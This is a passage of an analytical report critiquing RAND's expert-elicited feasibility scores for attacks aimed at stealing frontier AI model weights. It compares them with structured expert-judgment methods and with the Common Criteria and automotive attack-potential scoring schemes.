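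The table describes attacks on a company with SL1 security, but its main readers work at or worry about frontier AI developers, which may be better defended. In 2024 RAND listed several urgent measures, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and giving fewer people access to them. It said frontier developers had not yet fully implemented these measures. Such a developer was probably above SL1 in some respects and close to it in others.

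The published score is too high for an attack that a developer has prepared for. For example, the row for additional copies of the data gives both state classes a 5. That score should be much lower for a laboratory that tracks every copy of its weights, but the table doesn't show how much lower. Showing this would require 190 new scores for each of the four higher security levels, or 760 in total.

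For an attack the developer has ignored, the score may be about right or even too low. A large laboratory has more staff, suppliers and experimental software than an average technology company, so an attacker has more places to start. Lowering every score by a point because the laboratory has a good security team would be a mistake.

RAND defines SL1 as a system that can probably thwart amateurs. The table still gives a single amateur operation against an SL1 company a 40–60% chance of success with each of unpatched software, social engineering and exposed credentials. Both can be true because the table counts an operation as a success if it gets the attacker one step closer to the weights. An amateur who tricks an employee can meet that standard and still fail to steal the weights because the next barrier holds.

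### The same scale with another meaning

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also rate attacks from 1 to 5 and describe their method as the same one, adapted to research ideas. But their experts answered yes or no on whether each attack was feasible, and the researchers combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. A high score presumably means that most of the experts answered yes.

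Experts can all agree that an attack is feasible without giving it a high probability. Suppose ten experts each give an attack a 55% chance and call anything above 50% feasible. All ten would call the attack feasible, which would presumably produce a 5 on the 2026 scale. The same estimates would produce a 3 on the 2024 scale.

This makes it hard to interpret the largest difference between the two studies. In 2024 all five human intelligence vectors, including bribery and extortion, scored 1 for both OC1 and OC2. In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that participants rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class, even amateurs. Part of the gap is surely real, because an engineer can reveal a training technique in conversation but not terabytes of weights. The change of scale may account for some of the rest. Outsiders can't check how much, because the appendix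 that the 2026 report cites for its full scores doesn't contain them.

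## How expert judgments were gathered and combined

RAND's researchers filled in the 2024 grid mainly by talking to experts. They asked for estimates, drafted a table, invited corrections and then decided each of the 190 numbers themselves. Each number's reliability depends on whom they asked and how they handled conflicting answers.

### Thirty-two interviews and a draft table

| Background of the interviewees | Number |
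|---|---|
| Senior information security staff at frontier AI companies | 8 |
| National security officials who specialize in information security | 6 |
| Prominent information security experts from industry | 6 |
| Other senior staff at frontier AI companies | 6 |
| Independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers | 4 |
| Experts on insider threats | 2 |

Eighteen of the 32 experts worked or had worked for a frontier AI developer. They know the target well, but probably few of them have seen a state intelligence service at work. They also had an interest in the outcome. A high score can lead to expensive requirements for an AI company, but it can also get a security team a bigger budget, so it's hard to say whether this interest raised or lowered their scores. The six officials were the most likely to have seen evidence about the two state classes, OC4 and OC5.

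The first interviews were open-ended. RAND's interviewers asked which attacks AI developers should worry about, which ones developers underrated, and whether there were public examples. They skipped questions outside an expert's field. In later conversations, the researchers asked some experts to fill in or correct the table.

Experts first estimated feasibility on the 1-to-5 scale. RAND then asked experts what was wrong with its tentative scores. Finally, it held in-person workshops where the experts could argue with each other.

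RAND encouraged the experts to concentrate on scores they thought were mistaken, and most commented on only a minority of the vectors. This was a sensible use of their time, but it makes a missing comment hard to interpret. An expert who did not comment on the row for side-channel attacks may have agreed with the draft, or may have known nothing about side channels.

Some experts gave numbers, while others gave ranges or general remarks, so RAND couldn't simply calculate a mean. It describes each score as a rough, rounded average, a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion. Two careful analysts could arrive at different scores from the same interview notes, especially where the average is near the edge of a band.

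RAND limited this discretion with one rule, which was to disregard any claim that known cases directly contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attackers couldn't carry out an attack that several of its members had already carried out. The rule removes plain errors, but mostly ones that underestimate attackers. A lack of known cases can't refute a claim that a state can carry out an attack, because the state may have kept its operations secret. If the rule changed the scores at all, it probably raised them.

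### Where the experts agreed and where they didn't

Experts differed relatively little on the four hacking categories, which cover 15 of the 38 rows. They also agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two state classes. Sella Nevo, the report's first author, explained to 80,000 Hours that defenders see tens of thousands of amateur and opportunistic attacks every year, and fewer from organized groups, though still enough for a decent understanding. Nevo said there is "huge uncertainty" about top state operations.

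The scale itself may account for some of the agreement about weak attackers, because an expert who puts an amateur's chance of success at 2% and one who puts it at 18% would both give a score of 1.

The answers RAND received varied widely for four other categories: unusual access to data or networks, physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. These categories contain 18 rows, which makes 36 cells across the two state columns. The scores in those cells are the most likely to be compromises between people who disagreed sharply. People disagreed especially about side-channel attacks and direct access to zero-days at scale, even though the latter belongs to a hacking category.

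Nevo told 80,000 Hours that, at the extremes, some experts thought standard industry practice was enough to stop even the most capable states, while others thought nothing physically possible would stop them. Nevo thinks known breaches clearly refute the first view, and that the second is overstated because states have failed to get some secrets they wanted. There is still a wide range of views between the two.

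Most experts agreed that nobody could be confident about AI-specific attacks, such as extracting a model through its answers. RAND treats this as a consensus about uncertainty and calls for more research. The table doesn't show this uncertainty, since a 3 for one of these attacks looks the same as a 3 for wrongly configured software.

The experts also agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk and deserved significant effort, though their answers on human intelligence varied. These views are compatible because someone can be sure that a dishonest employee would do great damage and still have little idea how often a crime syndicate could recruit one.

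### Delphi and IDEA

There are more formal ways to combine expert opinions. One of the best known is the Delphi method, which RAND itself developed in the 1950s. Experts answer separately and anonymously, a coordinator sends them a summary of the group's answers, and they revise their own over several rounds. In an early exercise, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and the last from 167 to 360. The final range has never been tested, and agreement after several rounds doesn't show that the estimates became more accurate.

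The IDEA protocol is a newer version of Delphi. The letters stand for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate." Each expert first studies the question alone and gives four numbers:

- the lowest plausible value
- the highest plausible value
- a best guess
- how confident the expert is that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values

The experts then compare and discuss their answers, and each gives a second private estimate. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues explain in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) that the discussion is meant to share evidence, clear up ambiguous wording and make people think harder, rather than to produce a consensus. If the experts still disagree, the analyst combines their second estimates mathematically. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adopts the four-number format to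 reduce overconfidence, and cites the nuclear power industry as a precedent for relying on structured expert judgment.

RAND's procedure also uses repeated rounds and discussion, but it has no fixed set of questions that every expert answers, no private final estimate from each expert, and no fixed formula for turning answers into a score.

### Weighting experts by their record

Delphi and IDEA usually give each expert equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, set out an alternative in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). His "classical model" tests the experts first and gives more weight to those who do well.

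The test consists of questions whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't, such as how many flaws a software vendor fixed last year. For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. These expected shares are written p₁ to p₄, and the shares observed over N questions are written s₁ to s₄.

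The calibration score measures how well the two sets of shares match:

Calibration = P(χ² ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

Here χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would appear at least this poorly calibrated by chance. It ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges so wide that they are useless, so Cooke added an information score. For each question, the analyst sets a background range that covers all plausible answers and works out the share rᵢ of it that falls in each of the expert's four intervals:

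Information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), averaged over the questions

If the background range runs from 0 to 100, an expert whose three values are 20, 30 and 40 scores 1.16 on that question. An expert who gives 5, 45 and 90 scores 0.02, because those values add almost no information beyond the range itself.

An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff, often 0.05. The analyst then scales the weights to add up to 100%. In an invented example with three experts and 20 test questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would expect 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers to fall in the four intervals.

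| Expert | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 0.83 | 0.6 | 80% |
| B | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 20% |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 1.8 | 0% |

For B, the observed shares are 15%, 35%, 35% and 15%. The sum in the calibration formula is 0.154, and multiplying it by 2N, or 40, gives 6.15. A chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least that large about 10% of the time. C gave the narrowest ranges, but half of the true answers fell outside them.

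Now suppose that A, B and C put a crime syndicate's chance of success with some attack at 30%, 50% and 90%. With equal weights the average is 57%, a score of 3 on RAND's scale. With Cooke's weights it is 34%, a score of 2. (The full method combines each expert's whole range of uncertainty, but single numbers are enough to show the effect.)

Researchers have long disagreed about whether performance weighting beats equal weighting. Abigail Colson and Cooke compared the two across 33 studies in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). On the questions used to set the weights, performance weighting did better in all but one study, as expected. In a fairer test, which set the weights with some of the questions and checked them on the rest, it did better in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combines calibration and information. Its advantage came from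 narrower ranges, and it was somewhat less well calibrated than equal weighting on the held-out questions. An analyst who mostly fears overconfidence could therefore reasonably stay with equal weights.

Security researchers Teodor Sommestad, Hannes Holm and Mathias Ekstedt also used the method in *Estimates of Success Rates of Remote Arbitrary Code Execution Attacks* (2012), applying it to 24 scenarios in which an attacker tries to run code on someone else's machine. For attacks on servers, expected success rates ranged from 15% to 67%, depending largely on the defenses in place. So researchers can test and weight security experts on ordinary hacking questions, though this is also the area where RAND's experts disagreed least.

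There seems to be little direct evidence on how well calibrated security experts are about state operations. People in many fields give ranges that are too narrow, and security experts probably do too. Some senior people told Nevo that standard practice is sufficient, and others that it is hopeless against the same attacker, so some of them must be badly wrong.

### Two recent trials on AI and cyber risk

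Murray and colleagues piloted a formal protocol with real security experts. They asked how likely a crime group was to succeed in creating malware with the help of a language model. The experts gave an estimate for each of five hacking puzzles from Cybench, a test of models' cyber skills, assuming each time that the puzzle was the hardest the model could solve. The researchers told them that the group's chance without a model was 25%.

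Of 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. The researchers excluded responses from two who had misread what was asked. The workshop lasted two hours, with 15 minutes for each puzzle: seven and a half to read it and make an estimate, five to discuss it, and two and a half to revise the estimate. The experts judged that early 2025 models raised the group's chance to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

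Murray and colleagues split the experts into two groups and published each expert's estimates, so readers can see how they changed with discussion. On the fourth puzzle, the three remaining experts in one group estimated 40%, 55% and 60% before discussion and 55%, 60% and 60% after it. The two in the other group started at 32% and 35% and both ended at 33%. Estimates converged within each group, but the gap between the group averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points.

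The group with the higher estimate reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that could solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. The group with the lower estimate thought that puzzles were too tidy to reveal much about real malware work, and that few people knew how to use a model well. Both arguments are reasonable, but if only one group had met, the published answer would have suggested far more agreement among experts than there was. The same could have happened in RAND's workshops.

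Many of the participants' questions were about the scenario, such as how strong the target's defenses were and how long the attackers had. A formal protocol doesn't make up for leaving out these details. RAND did better here because it gave its experts a standard target and its attacker classes come with time limits.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer study. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts considered a ransomware attack by an OC3 group on a small or medium-sized business. Each had 50 estimates to make, covering ten uncertain factors at five levels of AI ability, and had to give a range and a written reason for each estimate. They did this twice, with a discussion in between led by superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction.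 The researchers say such a process takes weeks or months.

The nine experts differed greatly in how confident they were in their own ranges. They disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage done, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more about the effect of AI as the tasks it could solve became harder. Similarly, opinions in RAND's grid vary more as attackers become more capable and cases rarer.

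To save experts' time, Murray and colleagues also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary experts. Its probabilities closely followed the human ones. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, and its answers were less uncertain than the humans', especially about highly capable AI. A model could fill in all 190 of RAND's cells in minutes, but if the same pattern held there, its ranges would be narrowest, compared with the humans', in the cells the humans understand least. All five imaginary experts also draw on the same model's knowledge, so agreement among them is weak evidence that their answers are right.

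### RAND's 2026 study

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used a more structured procedure for RAND's July 2026 report on protecting research ideas. Two weeks before a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, they sent participants worksheets on the feasibility of attacks and the strength of defenses. Ten experts came to the two-day workshop and ten contributed remotely. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

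The researchers sorted the notes by theme and calculated "gap scores," which compare what attackers can do with how well each security level would stop them. They used the scores to strengthen or relax the levels, then asked participants and attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for corrections.

Asking for ratings before the meeting is an improvement because people commit to their judgments before hearing anyone else's. However, the panel had only one specialist each in supply chain attacks, radio-frequency attacks, AI research and AI safety. It also included four security engineers, four security leaders, three human intelligence specialists, three hardware specialists and two product managers.

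The study lists 44 attack vectors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 38 as inherited from the 2024 report and six as new, including looking over someone's shoulder and coaxing ideas out of people in conversation. However, the new list omits some of the 2024 vectors, including distillation and direct access to zero-days at scale, the second of which had sharply divided the 2024 experts.

The report doesn't include its scores for the individual vectors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name several attacks that experts rated feasible even for amateurs, such as using exposed credentials and exploiting incorrect settings, but readers can't tell whether 11 of the 20 experts agreed or all 20 did. The rating scale is also unclear, because the chapter on attacks describes ratings from 1 to 5 instead of yes-or-no answers.

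When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts about defenses, some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protections, such as shielding against side channels, were necessary or worth the cost. Most from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. A similar split may explain the varied answers on physical attacks and side channels in the 2024 grid. If so, those scores depend heavily on who was consulted, and adding a few more former intelligence officers could raise them without any new evidence.

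The pool of people to invite is also small. Brass-Gershovich, who led the 2026 study, took part in the Cybench pilot and co-authored the longer study that followed it. Agreement among these projects would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement among separate panels.

### Would a stricter procedure have given better scores?

The draft scores are probably the weakest part of the 2024 procedure, because people who see a number before they answer tend to stay close to it. Changing a 4 to a 3 takes a reason and some confidence. In RAND's defense, some experts gave estimates before there was a draft, and RAND asked the others to look for mistakes. Publishing the early estimates beside the final scores would show more clearly how much the draft mattered.

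Another problem is the number of raters per cell, which RAND doesn't report. If eight experts commented on a row and their estimates typically differed from the average by 25 percentage points, sampling error alone would put a margin of about 17 points on either side of the average, nearly the width of a band. With three experts, the margin would be about 28 points. The best defense of so small a group is that three people who have worked on side-channel attacks are worth more than 30 who haven't, but readers need to know whether the comments came from people with that experience.

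Publishing the range of expert estimates would help most in the cells where experts disagreed. The score of 3 for side-channel attacks by OC5 could mean that most experts thought the chance was about even, or that half said 10% and half said 90%. A developer might accept a moderate risk in the first case and look for better evidence in the second. RAND does describe which categories were contentious, which many such tables don't. Adding the lowest and highest estimate for each cell would have taken little extra work, at least where experts gave numbers.

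A full IDEA exercise would have provided all of this but required much more work from the experts. Four numbers for each of 190 cells is 760 numbers per expert in each round. The nine experts in the ransomware study gave about 200 per round, and 34 of the 43 people approached for it never took part. A protocol that demanding might have left RAND with a few experts willing to complete it instead of 32 senior ones. RAND could still have used the protocol for the 36 most disputed cells and kept the informal method for the rest.

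RAND doesn't report asking its experts any test questions with known answers, so readers can't tell which experts deserved more weight. Such questions would be hard to write for state attackers because the most relevant answers are classified. An official who knows that a particular operation succeeded can't cite it, and a researcher without a clearance can't check the official's opinion. Test questions based on public information might make the weighting worse by favoring people who follow published breach reports. They could reduce the weight given to a former intelligence officer who knows a great deal about how states get into buildings but little about phishing statistics.

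This is a good argument against using Cooke's weights for OC4 and OC5. It is much weaker for OC1 to OC3, where plenty of public cases could be used to write questions. Even for the state columns, a government could privately test cleared experts on past operations and publish only their anonymous calibration scores. Outsiders would have to trust the government's account of what had succeeded, but they would at least learn whether the experts are usually right.

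## Scoring attacks by the effort they need

RAND asked its experts how likely each attack was to succeed, but laboratories that certify security products usually estimate how much effort an attack would take. The laboratories give points for the time, skill, information, access and equipment an attacker would need, and call the total the "attack potential". A high total means a hard attack, so the numbers run in the opposite direction from RAND's.

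The best-known points system is in Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the evaluators' manual of an international scheme for certifying products. A vendor claims that its product resists attackers up to a stated level. Evaluators look for weaknesses, test the promising ones and add up the points for each attack that works. The product fails if any working attack scores fewer points than the vendor's claim requires.

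### Five factors and a total

Elapsed time runs from first suspecting a weakness to carrying out the attack, and it includes the time spent developing a method.

Expertise means general skill, not knowledge of the particular product. A proficient person is familiar with how such products behave. An expert understands the underlying algorithms and hardware and can devise new attacks. The top level, "multiple experts", applies only when separate steps need experts in strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography. Several proficient people still count as proficient. RAND's attacker classes range from one person to a thousand, but most of the added people would not change the expertise score.

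Knowledge of the target means information about the product's design. It can be public, restricted (shared with other companies under a confidentiality agreement), sensitive (confined to certain teams) or critical (known to a few individuals).

The window of opportunity measures how much access the attack requires. Access is easy if the attacker needs less than a day and fewer than ten copies of the product, moderate if they need less than a month and fewer than a hundred copies, and difficult beyond that. If the attack needs no special access, or the attacker has unlimited access with no risk of detection, this factor adds nothing to the score. Sometimes there is no window, as when an attack on a key takes two weeks but the owner changes the key every week. AI developers can protect passwords and keys this way but not the weights themselves, because stolen weights keep working after the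 developer trains a new model.

Standard equipment is easy to buy or download. Specialized equipment takes some effort to acquire, and bespoke equipment is custom-made, restricted or very expensive.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day: 0; 1 week: 1; 2 weeks: 2; 1 month: 4; 2 months: 7; 3 months: 10; 4 months: 13; 5 months: 15; 6 months: 17; longer: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; multiple experts: 8 |
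| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0; restricted: 3; sensitive: 7; critical: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10; none: attack impossible |
| Equipment | Standard: 0; specialized: 4; bespoke: 7; multiple bespoke: 9 |

The total determines the attack potential that an attacker needs. A product can claim to resist only attackers below that level.

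| Total | Attack potential needed | Highest resistance the product can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | Basic |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-basic |
| 20–24 | High | Moderate |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | High |

Common Criteria's *Publications* page lists CEM:2022 with a set of mandatory corrections. ISO (2026), the international standards body, issued a new edition of its parallel standard, ISO/IEC 18045, in May 2026. Its list of main changes includes terminology and evaluators' tasks but not the points. The annex on vulnerability assessment, which is only guidance in CEM:2022, is now binding in the ISO standard.

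Common Criteria states that the points are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. Evaluators can choose a value between two levels when a factor falls near the boundary. They can also depart from the total to account for something the table omits, such as an attack's dependence on an unlikely coincidence. And since one weakness can make another easier to exploit, attacks that are hard individually may be easier in combination.

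The manual works through an attack on a system that protects accounts with a numeric passcode of four to six digits. No digit may repeat, and runs such as 7654 are forbidden. In the worst case the user picks four digits, which leaves 5,026 possibilities (5,040 minus 14 runs). The system limits an attacker to 60 guesses an hour, so finding the passcode takes about 42 hours on average. The attack scores 1 point under Common Criteria because it needs only a layman, standard equipment and a few days.

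That total doesn't quite follow from the table. The manual describes the attacker's access as easy, which should add a point. But easy access means less than a day, so 42 hours would count as moderate and bring the total to 5. The product fails either way, but for an attack near a boundary, this uncertainty could change the result.

### Finding an attack and repeating it

The general method combines the effort of finding an attack with the effort of carrying it out, but smart-card laboratories score the two separately. The first team may need weeks to work out an attack that others can repeat in a day. CESTI LETI, an evaluation laboratory, gives several reasons why smart cards need their own scoring table, including that attack techniques evolve extremely quickly and that powerful attacks are not necessarily costly.

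Common Criteria dropped the distinction from its general method in version 3.1, according to the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes*. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO L1+ Application of Attack Potential* (2021) lists the few recognized exceptions to the general table: smart cards, hardware devices with security boxes, and trusted execution environments (protected areas inside a processor).

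Thiebeauld (2015) gives an example in which an attacker extracts a complete encryption key from a secure chip.

| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the target | Critical: 6 | Public: 0 |
| Samples of the chip | Under ten: 0 | Under ten: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialized: 3 | Specialized: 4 |
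| Total | 17 | 9 |

The two parts add up to 26. Smart cards also have their own bands. GlobalPlatform (2026) gives these as 16–20 for resistance to basic attackers, 21–24 for enhanced-basic, 25–30 for moderate and 31 or more for high. A chip that this attack breaks could still be rated as resistant to moderate attackers.

The smart-card table gives as many points for a day spent repeating an attack as for nearly a month spent discovering it. That makes sense for bank cards, where much of the harm comes from criminals repeating a known attack on many cards. Weight theft is different because a single success is enough. If an attacker must start from nothing, the developer should count the points for both discovery and repetition. But if the attacker has already found a method that works on the developer's equipment, only the difficulty of repeating it still protects the weights.

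### Road vehicles

Carmakers use a table much like the Common Criteria one. It comes from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for vehicle electronics that ISO (2021) published with the engineering organization SAE International. Analysts rate the feasibility of each attack path as high, medium, low or very low, then combine that rating with the severity of the harm to get a risk value from 1 to 5. If several paths lead to the same harm, they can use the rating of the most feasible one.

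An annex to the standard offers three example methods. The first uses the same five factors, with the same points for expertise, knowledge, access and equipment. A total of 0–13 means high feasibility, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low and 25 or more very low (Breier and Hou, 2026, *Automotive Hardware Attacks*). These are the Common Criteria cutoffs with the two lowest-scoring bands merged and the labels reversed.

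The time scale is coarser, though. An attack gets 0 points if it takes up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 4 for up to a month, 17 for up to six months and 19 for anything longer. Suppose the other four factors add up to 8. An attack expected to take four weeks then totals 12, which rates as high feasibility, while one expected to take five weeks totals 25, which rates as very low. Under the Common Criteria table, the totals would be 12 and 15. Few people could predict whether an untried attack would take four weeks or five.

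The second method borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. It multiplies four numbers and a constant to get an exploitability score:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V depends on where the attacker must be, C on the complexity of the attack, P on the privileges the attacker needs first, and U on whether a user has to do something. An E of 1.05 or less means very low feasibility. An attack that needs physical access has a V of 0.20, so E can't exceed 0.91, however poorly the product is protected.

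The third method rates feasibility only by the attacker's position. It rates attacks over a network as high, attacks from an adjacent network as medium, attacks that need local access as low, and physical attacks as very low. It takes seconds to apply. But Breier and Hou point out that both this method and the CVSS-based one give an unprotected debugging port the same rating as a key inside a carefully tested secure chip.

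These two methods would be dangerous for a developer with valuable weights because they would put every attack that requires physical access to the hardware at the bottom of the list, whether the attacker was an amateur or a foreign intelligence service.

### Side-channel attacks under both standards

Side-channel attacks are among the routes to model weights best suited to a product standard, because they target a device. The example below assumes that the target is a server handling the weights in a guarded data center, and that the attack succeeds if it obtains a secret that brings the attacker closer to the weights. It also assumes that both standards define the access levels the same way. The first attacker must develop the method, while the second already has a working method and the necessary design information from earlier operations.

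| Factor | First attacker | Common Criteria | ISO/SAE 21434 | Attacker with a ready method | Both standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three months | 10 | 17 | Up to a week | 1 |
| Expertise | Experts in two different fields | 8 | 8 | Proficient | 3 |
| Knowledge | Restricted | 3 | 3 | Already obtained | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Difficult: at least a month of access | 10 | 10 | Moderate: up to a week of access | 4 |
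| Equipment | Specialized | 4 | 4 | Specialized | 4 |
| Total | | 35 | 42 | | 12 |
| Rating | | Beyond high | Very low feasibility | | Enhanced-basic; high feasibility |

The first attacker's total is well into the top band of both standards. For the second attacker, the same attack is highly feasible by the vehicle standard, and a product it defeated could be rated as resistant only to basic attackers. If the second attacker needed a month of access, the elapsed-time score would also rise to 4 and the total would be 21, which means high attack potential or low feasibility. If the attacker had unlimited access, perhaps as a trusted technician, the total would be 8.

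RAND scores side-channel attacks 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3 for OC1 through OC5. The first attacker's total seems to fit the low scores for OC1 to OC3, but effort alone doesn't explain them. A crime syndicate in OC3 has ten professionals, several months and $1 million, which may well cover everything in the example except a month of access to a guarded building. OC3's score of 1 must also reflect the difficulty of getting in, the chance that the weakness isn't there, or a lack of interest in such a slow attack.

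The second attacker's rating is much higher than anything in RAND's row, where even a top-priority state operation has only a 40–60% chance. The points describe an attack that works if the attacker makes the effort, while RAND's score also includes the chances that the weakness exists and that the attacker goes ahead. A state may also lack a ready method for the developer's particular hardware. RAND's experts gave especially varied answers about side-channel attacks, and some may have pictured the first attacker while others pictured the second.

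The two simpler vehicle methods also have trouble with this row because it covers several kinds of attack. Both rate an attack's feasibility as very low if the attacker must be beside the machine. But some side channels depend on timing, which an attacker may be able to measure over a network. The position-based method would rate those attacks as highly feasible. The CVSS formula would score a complex network attack that needs no privileges or user action at about 2.2, more than twice the cutoff for very low.

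### What an attack costs someone who already has the tools

The difference between the two attackers is also why RAND objects to judging feasibility by an attack's total cost. For a state that reuses its tools, the relevant figure is the marginal cost, the extra cost of one more attack given what it already has.

Suppose a tool costs $2 million to develop and $20,000 to use each time. An analyst who includes the development cost would price an attack at $2.02 million, about twice OC3's budget ceiling and a fifth of OC4's. An agency that already owns the tool pays only $20,000 for another attack. If the agency uses it 50 times, the average cost is $60,000 per attack.

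The points tables contain the same error in another form. Under Common Criteria, elapsed time includes the time spent finding the weakness and developing the method, so an evaluator counts months of work that a state may have finished years ago. Evaluators can lower an attack's score when a freely available tool reduces the expertise it needs, but not when an intelligence agency has a tool they don't know about.

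The objection has limits. Using a secret tool risks exposing it, and its owner may then have to replace it. If each use carried a 5% chance of losing the $2 million tool, the expected loss would be $100,000, raising the marginal cost from $20,000 to $120,000. That is still far below the full price, but the risk gives a state a reason to save its best tools for targets it cares about. The discount is also smaller for attacks that depend on one company's building, staff or custom hardware, since less of the earlier work carries over.

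Breier and Hou propose a rule for vehicles that would remove much of the error. Under this rule, analysts assume that the attacker is repeating a known attack unless there is evidence that each new unit requires fresh work. They also give no credit for the hardware's resistance until the required evidence exists. For weight theft, a developer could apply the assumption of a known attack in the columns for state attackers, and score amateurs as if no one had carried out the attack before. Applying the assumption to every attacker would make the most advanced attacks score as ordinary ones and leave the developer no way to set priorities.

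### Motives, recruits and moving targets

Common Criteria discusses attackers' motivation at length but gives it no points, partly because it is hard to derive the probability of an attack from motivation except at the extremes. The vendor or customer considers motivation earlier, when deciding which attackers the product should resist. This keeps attackers' ability separate from their willingness, whereas RAND's scores combine the two.

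The table is poorly suited to scoring the recruitment of people. A bribe that took a month to arrange and required no technical skill, inside information, special access or equipment would get 4 points, which both standards would put in their easiest band for any attacker. RAND, by contrast, gives bribery a 1 for amateurs and lone professionals and a 4 for OC3. The table has no factor for money, finding an employee who might accept, or the risk that the employee reports the offer.

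Technical attacks can also score fewer points when the attacker is an insider. Critical knowledge and difficult access add up to 21 points, enough by themselves to require high attack potential. A senior engineer may already have both, which would leave only the points for time, skill and equipment. An evaluator could score outsiders and employees separately, since a single total would be wrong for one of them.

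The method also needs a defined product. Common Criteria evaluators know which version they are testing, how the customer will use it and what attacks the vendor claims it resists. At the stricter levels they also study the design documents. An AI developer's network contains thousands of devices and accounts and changes every day, so a score for the whole company would be out of date before anyone finished calculating it. Laboratories could reasonably score the parts that stay fixed, such as a server's security chip or a locked-down system for running models.

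*FRAME* (2025) extends this approach to machine-learning systems by assessing what different attacks require, including the attacker's skills and resources. It could help with the AI-specific rows of RAND's grid, where most experts agreed there was great uncertainty, but not with the rows for bribery or armed break-ins.

### How far evaluators agree

A points system should make different evaluators' results comparable, and CESTI LETI lists this among the aims of the smart-card industry's joint work. But there seems to be little published evidence on how often two laboratories give the same attack the same total.

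Breier and Hou cite discouraging evidence from the car industry. Greiner and colleagues found that the points method gave inconsistent results that often didn't match reality. Analysts had very different ideas of what "window of opportunity" meant. Kamtam and colleagues found that this factor failed to distinguish remote attacks from physical ones, and replaced expert judgment of it with simulation.

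Breier and Hou scored an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a vehicle computer's check on its software. On the same hardware, the attack received all four feasibility ratings, depending on the assumptions about the attacker. It scored 27 points, or very low feasibility, for the first attacker to develop it, given unlimited access. For someone repeating a published attack, it scored 11 with unlimited access, 15 with a workshop's access, and 21 if they were a stranger who had to remove and replace the part unnoticed.

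A disagreement of one level on one factor can change the result by two ratings. Moving access from moderate to difficult adds 6 points, and the band for low feasibility is only 5 points wide, so an attack with 19 points would go from medium to very low. Companies can also adjust the scales. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) notes that scoring standards vary between regions, companies and even products, so the same total may not mean the same thing at two carmakers.

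CVSS has similar problems. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) found that 85% of the evaluators surveyed considered it inconsistent, although 80% of participants still found it useful. Thirty percent of users had never read the documentation. Training could presumably reduce disagreements that come from not knowing the definitions, but it would do less for disagreements about how long an untested attack would take.

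Still, a disagreement about points is easier to investigate than one about a RAND score. If two evaluators give totals of 12 and 18, they can compare the five numbers behind each total and may find that they differ only about access. They can then check how long a visitor could stay near the equipment. Common Criteria also requires evaluators to record the factors and points for each exploitable weakness, and to document their tests well enough for someone else to repeat them. Two experts who give an attack a 2 and a 4 on RAND's scale may differ about the target, the attacker's skill or the attacker's nerve, and the published table doesn't show which.

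The five factors are useful even without the points. Breier and Hou say that one attack path "dominates" another if it can cause at least the same harm and needs no more of any factor. The harder path then adds no risk while the easier one remains open. In their review of ten published attacks on vehicle components, seven included a debugging, programming, startup, diagnostic or update mechanism, and only four included an attack on a cryptographic computation. An AI developer with a forgotten copy of its weights on a poorly protected server should remove that copy before paying for a side-channel test. Once the copy is gone, the side channel may be the easiest route, so the developer has to assess it again.

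## What leaked state hacking tools show about top-tier attackers

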